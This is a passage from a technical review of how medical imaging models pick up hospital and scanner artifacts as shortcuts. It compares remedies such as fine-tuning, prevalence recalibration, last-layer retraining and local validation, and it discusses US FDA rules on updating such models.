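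A fourth method, maximum mean discrepancy, reached only 0.49 on the reversed lung-fluid data. Müller and Berens suspect that it is sensitive to how the features are distributed. Their formula may also be a poor measure of dependence, because it only compares the distributions of z₁ and z₂. If z₁ and z₂ were identical, their distributions would match even though they were completely dependent.

The researchers also tested whether the patient's sex could be recovered from z₁. Accuracy was 85% after standard training, 67% after balancing alone, and 54% after balancing with distance correlation (chance is 50%). Balancing alone left much more information about sex in z₁ than balancing with distance correlation did, yet the two methods predicted lung fluid about equally well on the reversed data.

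### Fine-tuning ten pathology models

In July 2026, Filiot and colleagues reported results for fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further. Most other remedies for foundation models adjust the images or the finished representation. The researchers, most of them at the company Waiv, instead changed the networks themselves, without using diagnostic labels. The average robustness index of ten pathology models rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. The table gives a selection, with separate figures for the Camelyon lymph-node data:

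| Model | Average before | Average after | Camelyon before | Camelyon after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.476 | 0.630 | 0.011 | 0.244 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.469 | 0.806 | 0.019 | 0.702 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.622 | 0.885 | 0.382 | 0.872 |
| UNI2-h | 0.757 | 0.908 | 0.544 | 0.901 |
| Virchow2 | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.799 | 0.935 |

Before fine-tuning, Phikon-v2's representations grouped patches partly by centre. Afterwards, they grouped them largely by tissue type and hardly at all by centre, even though none of the five Camelyon centres had supplied data for the fine-tuning.

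Overall, the models remained at least as useful for other tasks. On 63 tasks with whole slides, the average score rose from 54.9 to 56.6, and all ten models improved. The average correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411. Some scores fell slightly, such as H0-mini's on a set of tests with image patches.

The argument that removing hospital information also removes disease information concerns hospitals with different patients. Filiot and colleagues cite methods that instead train on images of the same tissue from different scanners. The disease is identical in each pair, so a network can learn to ignore the scanner without losing signs of disease.

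To see where in the network this happens, they also gave H-Optimus-0 a patch from one scanner and measured how well its representation could be used to find the same tissue in images from other scanners. After fine-tuning, the network reached a given score about eight layers earlier, and its final score rose from 0.91 to 0.99 out of 1. The researchers conclude that correcting only the final representation can reduce scanner effects but not remove them.

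A smaller change may also help. In *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on to pathology models using strongly altered images. The resulting features showed fewer signs of the dataset they came from, but the researchers say only that they "may" be more robust.

Filiot and colleagues acknowledge that the robustness index does not directly measure how well a model performs a particular task at a new hospital. They also did not train classifiers on data in which hospital and diagnosis were correlated. The index predicts some of the harm from such correlations, but how much fine-tuning reduces that harm is still untested.

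### Why the studies disagree

The benefit of these specialised methods depends heavily on how strong the spurious correlation is. When Müller and Berens varied its strength, the methods helped little for drusen until about 90% of the patients with the artificial filter also had the disease. At 98%, some methods raised the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5 on data where the correlation was reversed. The methods have little to correct in a benchmark with weaker correlations, or in one where the test hospitals share the training hospitals' correlations.

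It also matters whether researchers know what the artifact is. Müller and Berens had a label for the one nuisance they wanted to remove, and they tested the networks only on changes in that nuisance. At a real hospital, the scanner, the border and the patients' posture may all change together. Even if a method removes a labelled artifact, the network can still rely on another, as happened when DeGrave and colleagues cropped the letters from COVID-19 X-rays. Müller and Berens acknowledge this limitation.

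The choice of settings can also determine which method does best in a comparison. Suppose developers use unseen patients from hospitals A and B to choose λ for an adversarial penalty within each disease class. A model that uses the marker has an AUC of 0.914 on these patients, while one that uses only the patch has 0.80. The developers would therefore set λ to zero, which is standard training. Choosing λ on data with the reversed link would give a much better result, but it would require information about the new hospital that developers wouldn't normally have.

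Researchers have chosen models and training options in different ways. Müller and Berens chose training options separately for each dataset and method. For NuRD, Puli and colleagues chose models using held-out training data, weighted to remove the link between nuisance and label. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, they also tested Just Train Twice, which trains one model, then trains another with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. On photographs of birds, it raised worst-group accuracy from 72.0% to 86.5%. The method did not require background labels for the training photographs, but the researchers used background labels in the validation data to decide when to stop training.

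## Correcting a finished model, and when to keep information about the hospital

Developers can sometimes correct a model's reliance on a hospital artifact without retraining the whole network. If they know how much the artifact contributes to each prediction, they can remove that contribution afterwards. It is less obvious that they should, because knowing a patient's hospital can help predict the patient's actual risk.

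### Correcting for prevalence

By the log-odds formula, the two-hospital model gives marked and unmarked patients with the same lungs different risks only because it has learned a different prevalence for each group. Developers can replace both prevalences with a common reference:

corrected odds = predicted odds ÷ group's training odds × reference odds.

The training odds of pneumonia are 40/60 for patients with the marker and 1/99 for patients without it. With a reference prevalence of 10%, the reference odds are 1/9.

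| Group and sign | Predicted risk | Predicted odds ÷ training odds | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, patch | 72.7% | 4 | 30.8% |
| Marker, no patch | 14.3% | 0.25 | 2.7% |
| No marker, patch | 3.9% | 4 | 30.8% |
| No marker, no patch | 0.25% | 0.25 | 2.7% |

The marker no longer affects the prediction. At the hospital where the link between marker and pneumonia reverses, the AUC rises from 0.32 to 0.80, but the pooled AUC at hospitals A and B falls from 0.914 to 0.80. The choice of reference prevalence changes the probabilities but not the ranking, so a hospital can use its own prevalence.

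The formula never changes the order of patients within a group, so it can't help a model that has learned nothing about the disease. If a model used only the marker, the correction would give every patient a risk of 10%.

Developers also have to correct for the clue that the model responds to, which may not be the hospital itself. At a hospital where half of the X-rays have the marker regardless of disease, a single correction for the whole hospital leaves the AUC at 0.65, while correcting marked and unmarked X-rays separately raises it to 0.80. An unfamiliar marker is a worse problem, because developers may be wrong about how the network treats it. Suppose a network treats a third hospital's round marker as no marker and predicts 3.9% for a patient with the patch. If the developers assume that the network treats it as A's marker, they divide by the wrong odds and get 0.7%, when the true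 risk at a local prevalence of 10% is 30.8%.

### A test with chest drains

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen tested this kind of correction on their network that used chest drains as a shortcut for detecting collapsed lungs. They fitted one calibration curve for patients with drains and another for patients without, using 577 validation images weighted so that sick and healthy patients counted equally in each group. The AUC rose from 0.23 to 0.73 on cases that contradicted the link between drain and disease, and fell from 0.995 to 0.73 on cases that fit it.

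In both test sets, every comparison of a sick patient with a healthy one also compares a patient with a drain to one without. Shifting one group's scores relative to the other's therefore changes both AUCs. If the network had learned only to recognise drains, equalising the groups would have brought both AUCs to about 0.5. The AUC of 0.73 means that the scores still contained information about the lung itself.

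The researchers also used two foundation models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight. They left both models unchanged and trained only a small classifier on the representations. The table includes a rival method, which retrains the final step on balanced data.

| Network | Method | AUC, cases that fit the link | AUC, cases that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | Standard training | 0.995 | 0.23 |
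| DenseNet | Recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet | Final step retrained | 0.81 | 0.45 |
| MedSigLIP | Standard training | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| MedSigLIP | Recalibrated | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| MedSigLIP | Final step retrained | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| MedImageInsight | Standard training | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| MedImageInsight | Recalibrated | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| MedImageInsight | Final step retrained | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Recalibration overcorrected with both foundation models, and the classifiers then performed better on cases that contradicted the link between drains and collapsed lungs than on cases that fit it. One possible reason is that a drain helps the lung expand again, so a collapsed lung may be easier to see in a patient who hasn't had a drain yet.

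Kina and Petersen also tried a correction during training. It penalises a classifier if the average score for sick patients differs between those with and without drains, and does the same for healthy patients. With MedImageInsight, this gave AUCs of 0.77 and 0.89, slightly better overall than recalibration. It requires drain labels only during training, whereas recalibration requires them for every new patient. In a second X-ray collection, recalibration did best, beating even a method that requires someone to mark the location of the disease on the training images.

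These are large improvements, but the CheXpert test had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and diagnosis, so an AUC of 0.73 has a standard error of about 0.07. The researchers also kept only the images on which the network that labelled the drains was most confident. A hospital would have to handle the uncertain images too, and a wrong label would lead to the wrong correction. The study also covers only one shortcut, and a chest drain is a trace of treatment rather than a site artifact. Every new patient either has a drain or doesn't, so the two calibration curves cover everyone, but a new hospital's scanner may not belong to any group in the training data.

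### Retraining only the final step

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) describes the rival method. Developers train a network in the standard way, discard its final layer, and train a new one on a small dataset with groups of equal size, leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

In the two-hospital example, held-out data like the training data would contain only ten sick patients from B, so the balanced set would have ten patients from each of the four groups, or 40 in all. Because this set is balanced, using the marker wouldn't improve the new final step's predictions. Apart from chance variation, the new step predicts the same risks as worst-group training, and developers have to adjust them to the local prevalence in the same way. Unlike recalibration by group, this method doesn't require checking each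 new X-ray for the marker.

Kirichenko and colleagues tested the method on standard benchmarks with photographs and text. These are the worst-group accuracies:

| Task (and misleading clue) | Standard training | Final step retrained | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of bird | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |
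| Toxic comments (groups mentioned) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% |

Retraining the final step did about as well as worst-group training, which needs group labels for all the training data. Retraining works because a network can learn a real feature but give it too little weight. The researchers showed this with images much like those of Shah and colleagues, who had found that networks ignored a photograph placed below a simple digit. Even when a network misclassified every mismatched image, its representation often contained enough information to classify the lower half.

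The exception was the hardest version, in which the lower half of each image showed a car or truck and the digit always matched it in training. The network had not learned the difficult feature well enough for a new final step to recover it. It did learn the feature well enough when even 1% of training images broke the pattern. This is discouraging for the early COVID-19 datasets that contained no such images.

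Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) also tested the method on photographs of skin lesions in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, with less clear-cut results. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured sticker beside them, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by digitally adding stickers to some malignant images.

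| Group | Accuracy, standard training | Accuracy, final step retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no sticker | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, sticker | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no sticker | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted sticker | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The retrained model found many more cancers but mistook benign lesions without stickers for cancer more often. The lowest accuracy in any group rose from 64.4% to 77.7%. Oddly, for both diagnoses, the retrained model was more accurate on images with stickers than on images without them. It may have learned to tell real stickers from pasted ones, since only malignant images in the balanced data had pasted stickers.

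Le and colleagues also found that some numbers in the representation mixed the two features, depending on the lesion when there was no sticker and on the sticker when there was one. A new final step can change the weight of such a number, but it can't separate the two features. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note another weakness, that a network can discard useful features before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by training the new classifier on features from all layers.

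In the chest-drain study, recalibration clearly beat retraining the final step, probably because recalibration fits only a simple curve for each group. Retraining the final step requires estimating a weight for every number in the representation, which is hard with few balanced images. Recalibration's advantage may shrink with more data.

### The case for ignoring the hospital

All these corrections make predictions depend less on the hospital. The case for them is strongest when developers don't know where doctors will use the model. In the two-hospital example, a model that uses only the cloudy patch has a log loss of 0.38 whether the link with the marker holds or reverses. A model that also uses the marker has a loss of 0.27 if the link holds and 0.95 if it reverses. If these are the only two possibilities, ignoring the marker gives a lower expected loss once the chance of a reversal exceeds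 about one in six. If the link might disappear instead of reversing, that threshold is about one in three.

Most developers would struggle to estimate that chance, because a hospital can suddenly change its markers, scanners or test schedule, and nobody is likely to tell the developer.

Vallée (2026), in *Toward universal representations of the living*, makes a biological version of the argument using a program that warns doctors when a patient is getting worse. At its first hospital, the program does well partly by tracking how often staff order tests and check on the patient. It fails at a second hospital, where staff follow different routines, although human bodies work the same way in both. Vallée argues that the program should rely on how heart rate, blood pressure, breathing and oxygen levels change together.

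Vallée acknowledges that little direct evidence shows this proposal works better than simpler remedies such as recalibration. Vallée also accepts that a hospital's treatments and resources can affect a patient's outcome. A model that ignores them may lose useful information, in which case a separate model for each hospital may be better.

### The case for using the local prevalence

Once doctors know which hospital they are in, ignoring its pneumonia prevalence leads to worse decisions. Suppose hospitals A and B both use the corrected model, with its 10% reference prevalence, and order a CT scan for anyone with a predicted risk above 10%. Hospital A would scan only the 440 patients with the cloudy patch and miss 80 of its 400 pneumonia cases, even though patients without the patch have a true risk of 14.3% there. Hospital B would scan 206 patients to find eight cases, a true risk of 3.9%.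 If the model used each hospital's actual prevalence, the same 10% threshold would lead A to scan everyone and B to scan nobody.

But A and B can get the prevalence of pneumonia from their own records and put it into the formula, so the model doesn't need to get it from a marker. If the developers have first removed the marker's influence, the predictions stay right even if the technicians stop using markers. This resolves much of the apparent conflict, because a model can ignore traces of the hospital in the image and still use the hospital's information about its patients.

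A rough estimate of prevalence doesn't take many patients. If 20 of 200 recent patients had pneumonia, the estimate is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6% to 14%. A patient with the cloudy patch would then have a risk between 20% and 39%.

Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, go further and argue for using the nuisance itself, as long as the model adapts to its new relation with the disease. They train a model to predict the disease y and the nuisance z together, then adjust its output:

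p_new(y, z | x) is proportional to p_train(y, z | x) · p_new(y, z) / p_train(y, z).

Summing the results over z gives the risk of disease. The new frequencies, p_new(y, z), can be estimated from images without diagnoses. The method starts with the training frequencies and calculates how likely each new patient is to have each combination of disease and nuisance. It averages these probabilities over all patients to get better frequencies, then repeats both steps until the frequencies stop changing.

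The two-hospital example shows how this is possible. The cloudy patch appears in 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so if a share s of a group has it, the group's prevalence is (s − 0.2)/0.6. At the hospital where the link reverses, 44% of unmarked X-rays and 20.6% of marked ones show the patch, so the prevalences are 40% and 1%. With these figures, the model learns to treat a *missing* marker as a sign of disease, and its AUC is 0.914, compared with 0.80 if it ignored the marker.

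Sun and colleagues tested the method on X-rays from CheXpert, with fluid around the lungs as the disease and the patient's sex as the nuisance. They varied the correlation between the two across 21 test settings. Models trained the standard way did steadily worse as the correlation moved further from its training value, while models designed to ignore sex did about equally well throughout. The adapted model did better than both overall. Its advantage over the models that ignored sex disappeared when sex and disease were unrelated, because sex then gave no information about the disease.

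The method's weak point is its assumption that patients with the same disease status and nuisance look the same at every hospital. Suppose 10% of patients at a hospital have pneumonia, and a new scanner makes a cloudy patch appear on 30% of healthy lungs instead of 20%. The patch then appears on 35% of X-rays, and the formula gives a prevalence of 25% rather than 10%. The method also needs calibrated probabilities and a record of the nuisance for training patients. Sun and colleagues note that including more nuisances makes the assumption more plausible but the data harder to get.

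### Useful features that do not cause the disease

Another argument against discarding information is that models often do better when they keep features that have no causal effect on the outcome. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt compared models on 16 prediction tasks with tables of data, including diabetes, sepsis and death in hospital. They sorted the features by what researchers know about them. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as a possible effect.

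Models that used every feature were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, within the margin of error, on both familiar and new groups of people. Their accuracy fell no further on the new groups than that of models restricted to causes. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common outcome for everyone, partly because the restriction left them so few features. For death in hospital, it kept five of 7,491. Yet adding effects of the outcome to the causes improved accuracy on new groups in all five tasks where the researchers had identified such effects.

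This is good evidence against using only causes, but much weaker evidence about hospital markers. Cloudy lungs are an effect of pneumonia, so a model limited to causes couldn't use the best sign on the X-ray. The groups in the study also didn't always differ in the way hospitals do. In the diabetes task, for example, they were defined by race. In artificial data, Nastl and Hardt found that causal features did perform better once the difference between groups was large enough. A reversed marker might create a difference that large. They also cite earlier research suggesting that causal methods can help when a hospital changes its information system.

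*Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, April 2026) shows the same tension in images. The researchers studied patterns that help a network but mean nothing to a human, and that tiny pixel changes can reverse. To isolate these patterns, they altered each training image slightly so that a network mistook it for a randomly chosen class, then labelled it as that class. To a doctor, the images would have looked unchanged but mislabelled. A new network trained on them still reached 81.6% balanced accuracy on ordinary pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%.

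The researchers also trained networks to resist such tiny changes, which discourages them from using the fragile patterns. They tested these networks on ordinary images and on images with artificial blur, noise and other distortions:

| Images | Training | Balanced accuracy, ordinary | Balanced accuracy, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | Standard | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Tissue slides | Resistant | 76.1% | 45.8% |
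| Retinal scans | Standard | 82.9% | 27.7% |
| Retinal scans | Resistant | 72.6% | 60.9% |

The fragile patterns helped on images like those in training and hurt on distorted ones, except in the pneumonia data. Mouton and colleagues conclude that the choice should depend on where doctors will use the model. But some fragile patterns may be real signs of disease too fine for people to see, rather than hospital artifacts. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, and none of the tests used a new hospital.

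### Checking and adjusting a model at each hospital

If the right choice depends on the hospital, someone has to check the model there. *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) argues that good results at one or two outside hospitals are too little evidence that a model will work at the next one. It proposes testing a model at every hospital before doctors use it, and again at intervals afterwards. This is consistent with Van Calster and colleagues' point that patients and measurements differ between places and change over time.

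The hospital would first test the model on its past records. It would then run the model in "silent mode", recording predictions for new patients and comparing them with what happened. Developers could use the same data to adjust the model before doctors rely on it. Youssef and colleagues say that even a small amount of local data can help. They give the example of Epic, which announced that it would tune its sepsis prediction model to each hospital's patients after the model drew criticism for its performance at individual hospitals.

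They even say that some models shouldn't work everywhere. A program that predicts which patients will return to hospital uses information about how staff deliver care, so they would want an explanation if it did equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai.

The case for local tuning and testing is convincing for models that depend on local routines and for hospitals with enough patients to test them. It is weaker for a small clinic that sees a few cases a year. Local tuning and testing can also reward a model for recognising the pneumonia ward's own X-ray machine. Such a model will fail when the ward gets a new machine, which is a good reason to repeat the test after any such change as well as on a fixed schedule.

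### What US rules allow

US rules can allow local adjustment if the developer plans it in advance. Under the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)'s *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), developers can submit a plan for future changes when they apply to sell an AI-enabled medical device. The plan has to describe the changes, how the developer will make and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again each time.

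Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* explains that a device's update plan may cover automatic or manual updates for a single site, as long as the device keeps its intended use. A plan could therefore presumably include recalibrating a pneumonia model to each hospital's prevalence. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a change needs a new submission if it is outside the plan or fails the plan's criteria.

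Some software may now avoid this process. Mondaq's *FDA Loosens The Reins* reports that in January 2026 the FDA relaxed its approach to programs that support doctors' decisions, including some that calculate risk scores. A program doesn't qualify if it uses input data with no established relevance to its recommendation. On a plain reading, that would exclude a risk score that took the make of the scanner as an input. It is less clear whether it would exclude a network that infers the make from its other inputs.
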